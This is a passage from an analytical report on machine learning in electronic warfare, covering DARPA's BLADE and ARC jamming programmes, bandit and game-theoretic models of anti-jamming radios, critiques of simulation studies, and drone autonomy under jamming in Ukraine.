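DARPA and its contractors have not said publicly whether BLADE or ARC used RL. They write of "machine learning", which could mean any method in the table. Josh Niedzwiecki of BAE told Defense News that his company used an "optimization algorithm" to choose a technique from past experience, but he was describing how to protect an aircraft's radio from a jammer. On the attacking side, Tranquilli says that BAE combines expert knowledge with observations of what works. That description would fit either a running success score for each response or an RL policy that plans several moves ahead.

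The clearest public example of RL in this field is in radar rather than jamming. The U.S. Army's *Army fast-tracks adaptable radars for congested environments* describes research that uses deep RL to help a radar detect and track objects in crowded spectrum. A radar can measure its own performance, so its reward does not depend on guessing what is happening inside someone else's equipment.

A jammer also has very few chances to learn. Haigh warns that a rare radar mode may be lethal before a system has observed it more than once, whereas Swift, the racing drone, needed 100 million simulated steps before its first corrected flight. She adds that a single transceiver can have more than 1,000 adjustable parameters. She proposes training a deep network before the mission, freezing almost all of it, and retraining only a small final part in use. The system also needs knowledge of physics and engineering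 to estimate how a response will perform in conditions where it is untested.

### BLADE takes to the air

In its solicitation for BLADE, DARPA asked for a system that could counter battlefield radios, command networks and the radio triggers of improvised bombs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010). Several jammers were to form a network that performed better as more joined. DARPA planned a four-year programme that would move from algorithms to a real-time system and then to a networked prototype.

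BAE won an $8 million contract, according to AFCEA's *BAE Wins Adaptive Electronic Warfare Contract*. Lockheed Martin did the work that was tested in flight, and AFCEA's *DARPA Awards BLADE Phase 3 Contract* puts its contract at $29.4 million after the third phase. Defense One had expected the effort to finish in 2012, but the flight demonstration took place in February 2016.

*Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (I-Connect007, 2016) gives Lockheed's account of the airborne tests. Engineers from Lockheed and its subcontractor Raytheon flew for several hours over a government test site in a modified Piper Navajo, a small crewed propeller aircraft. The BLADE software, running on Raytheon's jamming equipment, sensed, characterised and jammed military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links on the ground, all instrumented for the test. More than 25 government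 observers watched.

Paul Tilghman, who had taken over both programmes, told Defense News that the testers gave the system almost no advance information about the radios it would encounter. He called the test successful but declined to give the success rate or name the service that would develop the technology further. The accounts also omit the number of attempts and any effect on other users of the spectrum. Lockheed says the system responded in "minutes, not months", much faster than laboratory work, but Vedula and colleagues concluded that the most advanced threats require a response within seconds to minutes.

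The tests are good evidence that the loop could run in an aircraft against real transmitters. They are much weaker evidence of the value of learning, because neither account compares BLADE with a simpler jammer. Noise spread across a whole band can block an unfamiliar radio without learning, though it wastes power and affects everyone else in the band. A learned response would have to be more effective, power-efficient or selective than such noise, and the published results do not show by how much it was.

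### ARC's contracts and its missing flight

ARC set a harder task. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012), the programme focused on ground and airborne radars that can switch quickly between surveillance, tracking and guiding missiles. The system had to counter several of these radars at once, run with or without a person in the loop, and save what it learned for analysis after the mission.

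Two teams competed. I-Connect007's *BAE Systems Extends Cognitive Electronic Warfare Development for DARPA* (2016) puts BAE's contract at $35.5 million in total. The other team combined algorithms from the US company Leidos with electronic-warfare hardware from Exelis, later part of L3Harris. ASDNews' *Exelis, Leidos Continue Work to Counter Future Radar Threats* (2015) values the subcontract for this work at up to $15.6 million. BAE says its system characterised and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, presumably one where the simulated radar reacted to the jamming. The company then planned to test the system against the most advanced radars in the US inventory, with a view to eventual use on fifth-generation fighters.

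Tilghman expected a flight demonstration in 2018 against radars that the playbook did not cover. DARPA's programme summary gives no result for it, and the contractors' statements predate it, so the public evidence for ARC is limited to laboratory work. Even a successful flight would have been an imperfect test, because American engineers know how American radars work, and that knowledge could influence the software's design even if they left the test radar out of its library.

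### What followed

DARPA's next step focused more on recognising signals than on choosing how to respond to them, though better recognition makes a good response more likely. Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* describes the Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme, which aimed to work out what signals occupy the spectrum and to identify individual transmitters by small quirks in their electronics. In an early study, a neural network was better than traditional methods at identifying how a signal carried its information at every noise level tested. BAE's part of the programme was worth $9.2 million, according to Space War.

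In a separate DARPA competition, the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, teams had to build radios that share crowded frequencies without human direction. Because these radios were meant to communicate, each could detect whether its own messages got through.

The military services worked on jamming itself. Under the US Navy's Reactive Electronic Attack Measures programme, Northrop Grumman developed machine-learning algorithms for the EA-18G Growler, a crewed jamming aircraft. Aviation Today reported a target of around 2025 for bringing them into the fleet. The company also proposed releasing expendable drones from the Growler to gather signals close to an opponent. The drones were described as sensors for the learning system, with no jamming role.

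The most direct link to a drone is a Lockheed jamming pod designed for the US Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the pod is meant to find and disrupt communications and radar, but that it has no clear deployment date after a change of strategy. The description does not indicate that the pod learns its responses. Since 2024, the Army has also made limited use of a smaller system that soldiers carry to survey and jam signals. This shows that the Army has fielded electronic attack, but it is not evidence that the system uses RL.

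In 2016, scientists working on these systems told Defense News that cognitive electronic warfare could reach the battlefield within a decade. A December 2025 survey by Military & Aerospace Electronics found no cognitive tool in full operational use, which suggests that progress has been slower. The finding is not conclusive, because militaries may keep such tools secret; a jammer loses some of its value once an opponent knows how it makes its choices. There is no publicly confirmed case of a fielded drone that uses RL to choose its jamming.

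### Judging success from the opponent's behaviour

A radio defending itself against interference can measure how well its messages are getting through. DSIAC's *AI and Machine Learning Enable Tactical Cognitive EW for the Soldier* (2016) describes a BAE system that can try different ways to send a message and scores each one by its bit-error rate, the share of transmitted bits that arrive wrong. A jammer would need the error rate at the opponent's receiver, which it cannot measure, so it has to infer its reward from signs it can observe.

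The inference is difficult even when nobody is trying to deceive the jammer. Suppose a radio falls silent in 90 percent of cases when jamming works and in 30 percent when it fails, perhaps because the operator has finished speaking or changed frequency. If the jamming had a 50 percent chance of working, silence raises that probability only to 75 percent. If the opponent deliberately falls silent in 80 percent of the failures, silence raises it only to 53 percent.

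A learner can then prefer the wrong response. Suppose response A really works 60 percent of the time and response B 30 percent, and the jammer earns a point whenever the radio falls silent.

| Response | Really works | Silence without deception | Silence if the opponent fakes it after B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| B | 30% | 48% | 83% |

Deception makes the learner choose B instead of the correct choice, A, and more experience makes it more confident in the mistake. The opponent has an advantage because its operators know whether their own link still works.

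How the designers define success also matters. Tilghman said in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that BLADE aimed to stop or deny the flow of information. Rewarding silence on one channel is a poor substitute for that aim, because the system could earn full reward by driving the radio to another channel, where the same conversation may continue.

Tranquilli says BAE's models infer the effect of jamming on a radar from what the radar physically must do to accomplish its task. *Realtime Electronic Countermeasure Assessment* (2022), a patent application, lists such signs, including a guided missile veering off course or a radar returning from tracking a target to searching for one. Behaviour that the radar needs for its task is harder to fake without putting that task at risk. A radar that acts as if it has lost an aircraft may really lose it, unless another sensor keeps tracking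 it. But the signs remain ambiguous, since a modern radar may also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the jammer.

Joe Ottaviano, who directed electronic warfare at Lockheed, told Military Embedded Systems that defining and measuring effectiveness was the biggest challenge his team faced in its work with the US Navy. Measurement is easier on an instrumented test range, where testers can read the result from the target's own equipment. In combat the jammer can only estimate its effect, so developers need to test that estimate as well as the jamming. If the opponent also learns, the accuracy of the estimate and the effectiveness of the jamming can both change as it adapts.

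### Other users of the spectrum

Tilghman argued that electronic warfare is a good place to develop autonomous AI because the software does not control a lethal system and can correct a bad decision almost immediately. The US directive on autonomy in weapons makes a related distinction, exempting some non-lethal systems aimed at equipment from senior review. The argument is reasonable for brief, harmless mistakes but weaker when someone depends on the signal at that moment. An ambulance crew can miss a call before the jamming stops, and an aircraft that relies on jamming for protection may be shot down if the jamming fails.

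A jammer's military targets can also have civilian uses. Mobile phones appear in the BLADE solicitation as bomb triggers and in the flight tests as targets, but people also use them to call for help. John Thompson of Northrop Grumman gave Aviation Today the example of an air traffic control radar that serves both hostile military aircraft and airliners. Even perfect identification would not settle whether to jam it. Thompson also noted that hostile emitters sometimes imitate neutral ones, which makes a learning system more likely to treat neutral signals as possible threats.

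Identification errors become more serious when hostile signals are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 signals in an area are hostile, and a classifier recognises 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about nine or ten hostile signals and about ten non-hostile ones. A system that jammed everything flagged would jam non-hostile signals at least as often as hostile ones.

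Designers could penalise an RL jammer for interfering with friendly and civilian signals, but the jammer can rarely observe such interference. A pilot who cannot hear a controller, for example, may transmit nothing that indicates the problem. Designers would then have to base the penalty on a model of who is nearby and what they need, and that model could be out of date.

Escalation is even harder to put into a reward. If a system on patrol jams an air-defence radar, the radar's operators may think an air strike is starting, and they could respond with force before anyone on the jamming side notices what the software did. Trying several responses in quick succession is a sensible way to learn, but the other side could see it as a deliberate and growing attack. The public accounts of BLADE and ARC do not cover this risk, so there is no published test of how either system would behave in a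 crisis short of war.

### Limits outside the learned policy

Some safeguards can work like run-time assurance on the X-62A, with a monitor that checks each command before the transmitter carries it out. Frequency and power suit this approach because engineers can set fixed limits for both.

**Protected frequencies** are bands in which the system may never transmit, such as those for distress calls and air traffic control. The rule is easy to state and test, but an opponent can escape jamming by moving into a protected band. Engineers also have to leave a margin around each band because transmitters leak some energy into neighbouring frequencies, and this further reduces the spectrum the policy can use. The protected list also includes frequencies that friendly units are using. These change with the operation, so the list needs regular updates, possibly over a link that the enemy is jamming.

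**Power limits** reduce the area in which jamming affects bystanders. In open space, cutting power to a quarter halves the distance at which interference has a given strength, and so cuts the affected area to a quarter. It also shortens the jammer's range against its target. A power limit does little to protect a civilian receiver that is closer to the jammer than the target is. A policy that needs more power than the limit allows to overcome an unfamiliar radio will fail.

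A **menu of approved responses** restricts the policy to actions that people have examined. The system in the 2022 patent application first looks for a countermeasure already proven against known radars. If it meets an unfamiliar radar, it tries candidates from the same library and assesses them as it goes. A companion application, *Realtime Electronic Countermeasure Optimization* (2022), also adjusts the chosen response while its effect is judged, for example by a human observer.

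This is much more cautious than what DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, described to Congress in 2016. The National Interest's *Revealed* (2016) quotes her as saying that AI would "on-the-fly create a new jamming profile". Reviewers can examine 20 responses one by one, but they can't examine the almost 10 million combinations that are possible if the software can adjust just ten parameters with five values each. The menu keeps review possible, but the right response to a new radar may not be on it, which brings back part of the problem that BLADE and ARC were supposed to solve. Even for an approved response, reviewers can establish what it transmits but not how an unknown radar or its operators will react.

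Human approval of each use would catch some mistakes but slow the response. Thompson expected people to remain in the loop for electronic attack, either approving each request as it arises or agreeing in advance that the system may act once it is sufficiently sure of the emitter's identity. Advance approval avoids the delay but depends on the system's confidence being accurate, which is least likely when the signal is unfamiliar. Chris Rappa of BAE told Aviation Today that when a system learns in real time, engineers may be able to reconstruct its reasoning only after the mission.

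Haigh concludes that testers of such systems must validate the learning process, because the model they test will change after deployment. They would need to measure how fast the system learns, how stable it stays and how well it judges its own confidence in new situations. Fixed limits on frequency and power reduce this work because they apply whatever the policy learns. An approved menu also helps, as long as the software cannot add to it without review. The patent application on assessment allows a system to update its library with what worked against a new radar. If the system can use such entries before anyone has checked them, the approved menu will gradually fill with techniques that only the software has evaluated.

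## A radio and a jammer that both learn

A drone's radio has a clearer reward to learn from than the jammers in BLADE and ARC, because it can count the messages that arrive. Learning is still difficult because the opposing jammer can change as soon as the radio finds a way around it.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest model of the radio's choice is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of that pick. A radio that transmits on channel 1 finds out whether that message arrived, but not whether channel 2 would have worked. It has to divide its transmissions between the channel with the best record and others that may be better. The survey *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists two classic bandit algorithms, EXP3 and UCB, among the methods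 for learning under unknown interference. The model also applies to the jammer, whose reward is a blocked message.

Regret measures what the learner lost by not using the best single option throughout. Let ℓ_t(x) be 1 if the jammer blocks channel x during transmission t, and 0 if it does not. For a radio that uses channels x_1 to x_T, the regret is:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t)\right] - \min_{y}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(y)\right]$$

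The first term counts the radio's blocked transmissions, and the second counts how often the jammer blocked the channel it attacked least. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) calls an algorithm no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T against every possible sequence of opposing moves. Total regret can still grow, but regret per transmission shrinks towards zero.

The second term assumes that the jammer would have made the same moves whatever the radio did. This is reasonable when the interference comes from a passing ship's radar. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts. Suppose the radio cycles through channels 1, 2 and 3, and the jammer always blocks the channel the radio last used. Every transmission gets through. The jammer blocks channel 1 only a third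 of the time, so the formula implies that a radio that stayed there would have succeeded on two-thirds of its transmissions. In fact, the jammer would have blocked every transmission after the first.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the learner with what would have happened if it had chosen y from the start, including the opponent's reactions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(y,\dots,y)$$

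The loss at each step now depends on everything the radio has done so far. Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee that this regret grows more slowly than T against every opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent that inflicts no loss unless the learner's first move is a particular one, in which case it inflicts the maximum loss at every later step and the learner can never recover.

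The guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to the last few moves. The learner holds each choice for a batch of rounds and learns from the average result, so most of each batch reflects the opponent's response to that choice alone. But against the jammer that follows the radio, holding each channel for ten transmissions gets at most one in ten through. The guarantee of low regret still holds but is of little use here, because it compares the radio with one that never changes channel, which would do even worse.

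A better benchmark would include strategies such as "always switch". *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses such a benchmark, the best policy in a set of policies that can base their choices on past observations. But it assumes that the opponent responds to the learner's recent policies by a fixed rule. A jammer that keeps learning breaks that assumption because its rule changes.

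### The three-channel game

Suppose that for each transmission the radio picks one of three channels and the jammer blocks one, neither seeing the other's choice. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. If the radio picks each channel with equal probability, two-thirds of its transmissions get through on average, whatever the jammer does. If the jammer blocks each channel with equal probability, the radio cannot average more than two-thirds, so two-thirds is the value of the game.

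| Radio | Jammer | Transmissions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 67% |
| Random | Repeats the radio's last channel | 67% |
| Cycles 1, 2, 3 | Repeats the radio's last channel | 100% |
| Cycles 1, 2, 3 | Has learned the cycle | 0% |
| Switches to either other channel at random | Repeats the radio's last channel | 100% |
| Switches to either other channel at random | Has learned that the radio always switches | 50% |

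The percentages exclude the first transmission. The cycling radio exploits the jammer's pattern perfectly, but its own cycle is also predictable, and a jammer that learns it blocks every transmission. Switching at random exploits the same pattern at a lower risk, since the jammer still has to guess between two channels.

A more cautious radio could stay on its channel 20 percent of the time and move to each of the other two 40 percent of the time. It would get 80 percent of its transmissions past the jammer that repeats, and 60 percent past one that had learned these odds. That is 13 percentage points better than random choice in the first case and 7 points worse in the second. Any radio that exploits a jammer's habit faces the same trade-off, because it must use some channel more than a third of the time in some situation, and a jammer that learns this can push its success below two-thirds.

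In the Stackelberg version of the game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower responds to it. A radio that leads gets nothing through if it has to reveal its actual channel. If it reveals only the probability of choosing each channel and then draws one in secret, it still gets two-thirds of its transmissions through, so moving first does not put it at a disadvantage. A jammer that can sense a transmission and block it before it ends is a follower that sees the actual channel, so choosing at random does not protect the radio.

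Yang and colleagues describe some studies that make the jammer the leader and others that make it the follower. *Stackelberg Game Approaches for Anti-jamming Defence in Wireless Networks* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2018) lists incomplete information, uncertainty and changing conditions among the obstacles. A drone needs to know its opponent's options and aims to calculate the best response, but it rarely does, so researchers turned to learning methods that find good strategies by trial and error.

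Several friendly radios make the problem harder, because they can also block one another. Two radios that choose among three channels at random collide a third of the time. In *Game-theoretic Learning Anti-jamming Approaches in Wireless Networks* (2022), a learned strategy for a game with several followers did better than random selection, but random selection is a weak baseline because it makes the users collide. *Cooperative Anti-Jamming for UAV Networks* (2021) treats channel selection by several drones as a Stackelberg game and adds a "local altruistic" game, in which each drone also takes other drones' results into account.

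### What a no-regret guarantee is worth

In the three-channel game, low regret does protect the radio, even from a jammer that reacts. The jammer blocks one channel per transmission, so over T transmissions it blocks at least one of the three channels no more than T/3 times on average. The radio's expected number of blocked transmissions exceeds that channel's by at most the regret, R_T, so it is at most T/3 + R_T. The argument requires only that the jammer choose its channel before it can sense the current transmission.

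EXP3 favours channels with good results but keeps trying all of them. Arora and colleagues give its regret limit as the square root of 7Tk ln k, where k is the number of options. For three channels, that implies these guarantees:

| Transmissions | Limit on regret | Guaranteed average success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 152 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 480 | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,803 | 66% |

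These are worst cases, and EXP3 would usually do better. But choosing channels at random guarantees 67 percent success from the first transmission, with no learning. Learning helps only when the jammer blocks some channel less often than others. If it blocks channel 2 only 10 percent of the time, a no-regret radio will approach 90 percent success, while a random one stays at 67. The no-regret guarantee adds nothing against the jammer that repeats the radio's last channel, because no single channel exploits that pattern.

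An opponent that knows the learning rule can also exploit it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, give the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that has paid off most against a particular penalty taker. If the penalty taker knows how he updates his choices, she can kick to one side partly to change where he dives next. In a zero-sum game, her extra gain can grow roughly with the square root of the number of kicks. Over 10,000 kicks, that is on the order of 100 extra successes, or 1 percent of kicks. Errors in the learner's feedback do not necessarily protect it, although the opponent can profit only under certain conditions.

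Real jamming is often not zero-sum, because both sides also want to save power and stay hidden. No-regret learning then gives weaker protection. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can secure at least what a Stackelberg leader would get. Against some common types of no-regret learner with more than two options, the player can get more.

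### What the simulations tested

*Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026), a study from the Kyiv Aviation Institute, comes closest to the three-channel game. It simulates a drone that picks one of 16 channels for each packet, using a small Q-learning network whose only input is the current channel. The jammer counts how often the radio has moved from each channel to each other channel and blocks the most likely next one. The network's reward is −2 for a blocked packet and up to 1 for a clean one, plus a small bonus for using the channels evenly.

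The network got 96.29 percent of packets past a jammer slightly stronger than the signal, and 97.27 percent past a jammer half as strong. It almost certainly did this by exploiting a predictable pattern in the simulated jammer's behavior. Grekhov and colleagues say instead that it learned to hop almost at random, leaving the jammer a 1 in 16 chance of guessing right, but random hopping would get only 93.75 percent of packets through. Their training record shows a larger gap. The success rates they list appear to be running totals, which would mean that 42 packets were blocked in the first 600 and only two in the next 800. Random hopping would have lost about 50 of those 800.

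Their measure of unpredictability would not reveal this, because it records how evenly the radio uses its channels. A fixed cycle through all 16 channels would get the highest possible score despite being completely predictable. Late in training, the network picked its top-rated next channel about 95 percent of the time, so a copy that no longer learned would follow nearly the same pattern on every flight. A jammer that gave more weight to recent hops might learn that pattern. Grekhov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a jammer that looks one hop back, yet they describe the result as a step towards "virtually invulnerable" links.

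They also claim that the system needs no shared keys or synchronisation, but the receiver has to know which channel to listen to. A conventional frequency-hopping radio shares a secret key with its receiver, so the receiver can follow a sequence that looks random to outsiders. Without a key, the receiver would have to monitor all 16 channels or run an identical copy of the network with identical inputs. They did not test ordinary keyed hopping, the obvious baseline.

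Three studies by the US company Nexcepta cover other kinds of jammer. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier RL work used jammers that do not respond to the radio's actions, which reduces the task to a bandit problem and produces policies that fail against a jammer that adapts. Their simulated jammer transmits only when it senses enough power. It becomes less sensitive after jamming, to save energy, and more sensitive after a quiet step. The study covers a single link and is not specific to drones.

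In the simplest test, the RL policy chose only how much power to use and was rewarded for the data rate. It collected 36,552 points, against 429 for a radio that always used full power. Constant full power is a very weak baseline because it always triggers the jammer. By the study's formulas, a radio fixed at 19 percent of full power would never have triggered the jammer and would have collected about 30,700 points. The learned policy therefore scored about 85 times as much as the full-power radio, but only about 19 percent more than a sensible fixed setting. An engineer would not know the right setting in advance, but a simple search through the power levels could find it.

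For groups of drones, *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulates ten pairs of radios that share four channels with a similar jammer. Its algorithm, QMIX, trains a Q-network for each pair and a mixing network that combines the pairs' estimates into one for the team. During training, the mixing network receives the jammer's state and every pair's transmissions. Afterwards, each pair acts only on its own measurements.

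The learned policies earned over 50 percent more reward than either of two simpler methods. One, UCB, rates each channel by its average result plus a bonus for channels it has rarely tried. The other stayed on a channel until interference rose. The comparison favours QMIX because UCB is designed for channels with steady averages, and here nine other pairs and the jammer keep changing them. In a simpler version without channel sharing, Abolhassani and colleagues also compared QMIX with an ideal controller that had access to the jammer's state. QMIX came close to it with ten channels but fell further behind with four.

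The Nexcepta jammers react by fixed rules, and Abolhassani and colleagues leave jammers that learn for future work. Grekhov and colleagues summarise a study by Yin and colleagues (2024) in which both the drones and an intelligent jammer adapt their channels and power. They report a figure of 23.3 percent relative to drones that learn separately, but don't explain what it measures.

None of the simulations described in detail above used a real radio. The earlier work that Grekhov and colleagues review includes one hardware prototype, a two-antenna receiver called JaX. It uses a neural network to detect jammers and then cancels their signals, so it does not have to predict the jammer's next move.

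### Can continual learning keep pace?

A radio that keeps learning in flight could, in principle, adapt to each new jamming method as it appears. The best evidence comes from Sagduyu and colleagues, who changed the jammer's position every 5,000 episodes. The reward fell suddenly after a change and recovered within a few episodes. But each episode was 200 transmissions, and the jammer only alternated between two positions, so later changes returned the radio to conditions it had already trained in. Yang and colleagues warn that advanced RL algorithms often need extensive training, which conflicts with real-time use.

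Whether a radio has enough samples depends on how fast it transmits and how often the jammer changes its method. At 200 transmissions a second, a radio could complete several of those episodes in a few seconds. That would be fast enough if the other side reprograms its jammers overnight, as the Ukrainian officer described for drones, but too slow if the jammer changes its method every second.

Feedback also arrives late and over the same contested link. If an acknowledgement takes 50 milliseconds, a radio that changes channel 200 times a second makes ten more choices before it receives the result of the first. A missing acknowledgement is also ambiguous, because the message may have arrived and only the reply been lost. If messages and acknowledgements each get through two-thirds of the time, independently, this happens in 40 percent of the cases where no acknowledgement arrives. Sagduyu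 and colleagues tested a related problem by giving the policy only the total received power instead of a clear sign of jamming. With two channels, its total reward fell by about 10 percent.

A jammer can also mislead the learner. Suppose a simple radio always uses the channel with the best average record, and earlier trials put channels 2 and 3 at 67 percent. The jammer leaves channel 1 alone for 600 transmissions and then blocks it every time. The radio keeps using channel 1 for 300 blocked transmissions, until that channel's average drops to 67 percent. Its success rate over all 900 transmissions is the same as random choice would have given, but it has lost contact for 300 transmissions in a row at a moment the jammer chose. A guarantee about average success does not ensure that an abort order sent during those 300 transmissions gets through.

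A shorter memory limits this trick but makes it easier to drive the radio off a good channel. If old results lose 20 percent of their weight at each step, the discount Panda and Guo used to choose between policies, two well-timed blocks cut the average for channel 1 to 64 percent, and the radio can then be driven off it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite work on reward poisoning, a more direct attack that alters the feedback itself. A little tampering can steer some bandit algorithms towards an option the attacker chooses. A jammer could do this by forging acknowledgements. Encryption can prevent forgery, but the jammer can still influence what the radio learns by blocking channels.

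The radio can also deceive the jammer. Yang and colleagues describe a defence that uses decoy signals or deliberately poor choices to mislead a jammer's predictions. In the three-channel game, the radio could send unimportant messages in a fixed cycle until the jammer has learned it, then break the cycle for the message that matters. The decoys use up time and power, and the radio has to infer from the jammer's outward behaviour whether the deception has worked. BLADE's designers faced the same problem.

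Learning a new pattern can also make the radio forget earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting in Jamming Mitigation*, Davaslioglu, Kompella and colleagues (2024) trained a network against a jammer that swept through four channels in order, then against a more complicated pattern, and then tested it on the sweep again.

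| Training method | Average reward on the first pattern |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the first pattern | 0.080 |
| Trained on the first, then the second | 0.079 |
| The same, with PackNet | 0.829 |

The network had forgotten the first pattern so completely that it did no better than a network never trained on it. PackNet avoids this by freezing the most important weights for each pattern and training only the rest on the next one. The averages come from five training runs with widely varying results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

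PackNet also has limited capacity. In one setting described by Davaslioglu and colleagues, half of the newly trained weights are freed after each pattern, which leaves only about 3 percent free after five patterns. The radio also needs a way to recognise when a new pattern begins. The experimenters knew when they had changed the jammer, but an opponent would not announce the change and could blend one pattern gradually into the next.

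Groups of drones also have to keep their policies up to date and consistent with one another. Abolhassani and colleagues suggest that radios could upload summaries of their experience to a central server, which would retrain the policies and send back new weights. More frequent updates would help most when channels are scarce, but that is when the radios have the least capacity to send them. A jammer that cuts off some of the drones could also leave the group with different versions of a policy that works only if every drone follows it.

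Engineers can limit the damage without predicting what the radio will learn. If a separate check caps the policy's chance of choosing any one channel at 40 percent, a jammer that blocks one channel in advance can stop at most 40 percent of transmissions on average, whatever it has learned about the radio. With 16 channels and a cap of 10 percent, at least 90 percent get through on average. The limit does not hold against a jammer that can block several channels at once or react before a transmission ends.

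## Ukraine: what autonomy drones use under real jamming

Many drone makers supplying the war in Ukraine have built drones that can finish an attack after losing their radio link, rather than trying to keep the link open as the learning radios in those simulations do. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports tens of thousands of jammers along the front, so the drones that work there are the best available evidence of which kinds of autonomy survive interference. They rely mainly on image recognition, map matching and conventional flight control. No drone in this war has been publicly documented navigating or attacking with a policy trained by RL.

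### Why jamming moved work onto the drone

The most common strike drone in this war is a small FPV quadrotor, like those used in racing but carrying an explosive. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover wide areas. The portable ones cut the link between pilot and drone as the pilot lines up the final approach. In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at the Ukrainian government's defence accelerator Brave1, said developers already expected that pilots at the front would soon have no connection to their drones (Hunder, *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones*).

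Besides enemy jamming, hills and buildings can break a drone's link by blocking the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour covers 44 to 67 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the target has already left. Software on the drone works directly from the camera and avoids most of the delay. Some of its benefit would therefore remain without jamming, so a higher hit rate is not by itself a measure of resistance to jamming.

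Other responses to jamming improve the radio or the satellite receiver. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone from the German company Quantum Systems, scans for interference and switches frequency. The simulated radios learned to do something similar, but CSIS's description of the Vector doesn't mention learning. Russian drones carry Kometa modules, which help their satellite navigation resist interference. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers attribute this to upgraded satellite navigation.

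### The last 500 metres

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes this drone by adding the TFL-1 terminal-guidance module to an inexpensive FPV quadrotor. The pilot flew it by hand and picked out an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The module takes control for about the last 500 metres of a flight. DroneXL (2026) gives a maximum of 1,000 metres for another drone that uses the company's system.

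According to CSIS, one algorithm in the module tracks the target from image to image and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. NPR reports that the network learned to recognise vehicles and flying objects from hours of combat footage, which suggests supervised learning. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the company, told NPR that such systems are "just sort of calculators". Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which draws on reporting by Le Monde, lists three modes: manual tracking, AI targeting, and an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured vehicles. The module costs between $50 and $100.

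In the test, the drone followed a moving vehicle without help. But the test involved one car on an open road with a cooperative driver, and NPR does not mention any jamming. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often the system works in combat.

Training images can limit a system like this as much as the guidance does. In Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, explains that a high-altitude reconnaissance drone sees vehicles from a different angle and distance than an FPV drone, so footage from one may not suit the other. The type of camera also matters. This mismatch resembles the simulation-to-reality gap, although all the images are real. Ukraine's defence ministry addresses it by letting developers train on footage that matches their drone's altitude, camera and resolution. The ministry also keeps a separate set of test images that includes vehicles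 under camouflage or anti-drone nets.

### Finding the way without satellites

Terminal guidance is useful only if the drone gets near the target. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide. CSIS reports that planners usually give them a route of more than 1,000 waypoints before take-off, based on intelligence about air defences. In flight, the drone's computer keeps it on the route by comparing its camera view with stored satellite and terrain data to work out where it is. This is close to the first step of the cascade that the Belfer Center proposed for American uncrewed jets.

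The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a similar system, called Susanin, on a variant of Russia's Geran-4 attack drone. Both sides' image matching needs a usable view of recognisable ground.

Visual-inertial odometry, the method Swift used to track its own motion, is harder at high altitude. A drone from the US company Skydio could at first navigate this way only below 30 metres, because it could not make out enough detail from higher up. Better geometric methods and more data raised the limit to 300 metres.

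Shield AI, whose agents flew the X-62A, also tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine. The company told CSIS that the drone operated successfully with seven powerful jammers running at once. On a later mission, it flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike, so it evidently had a working link for at least part of the mission. Its software used factor graph optimisation, an estimation method rather than RL, to find the path that best fit all the measurements from its cameras, GPS and inertial sensors.

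### The evidence for reinforcement learning

CSIS says that some Ukrainian target-recognition systems use RL, and that RL can help drones adapt to new enemy tactics. But it doesn't name any of these systems, and its case studies all describe other methods. It also says that battlefield use is limited to basic recognition and tracking, so its remarks about RL are weak evidence that anyone has fielded it.

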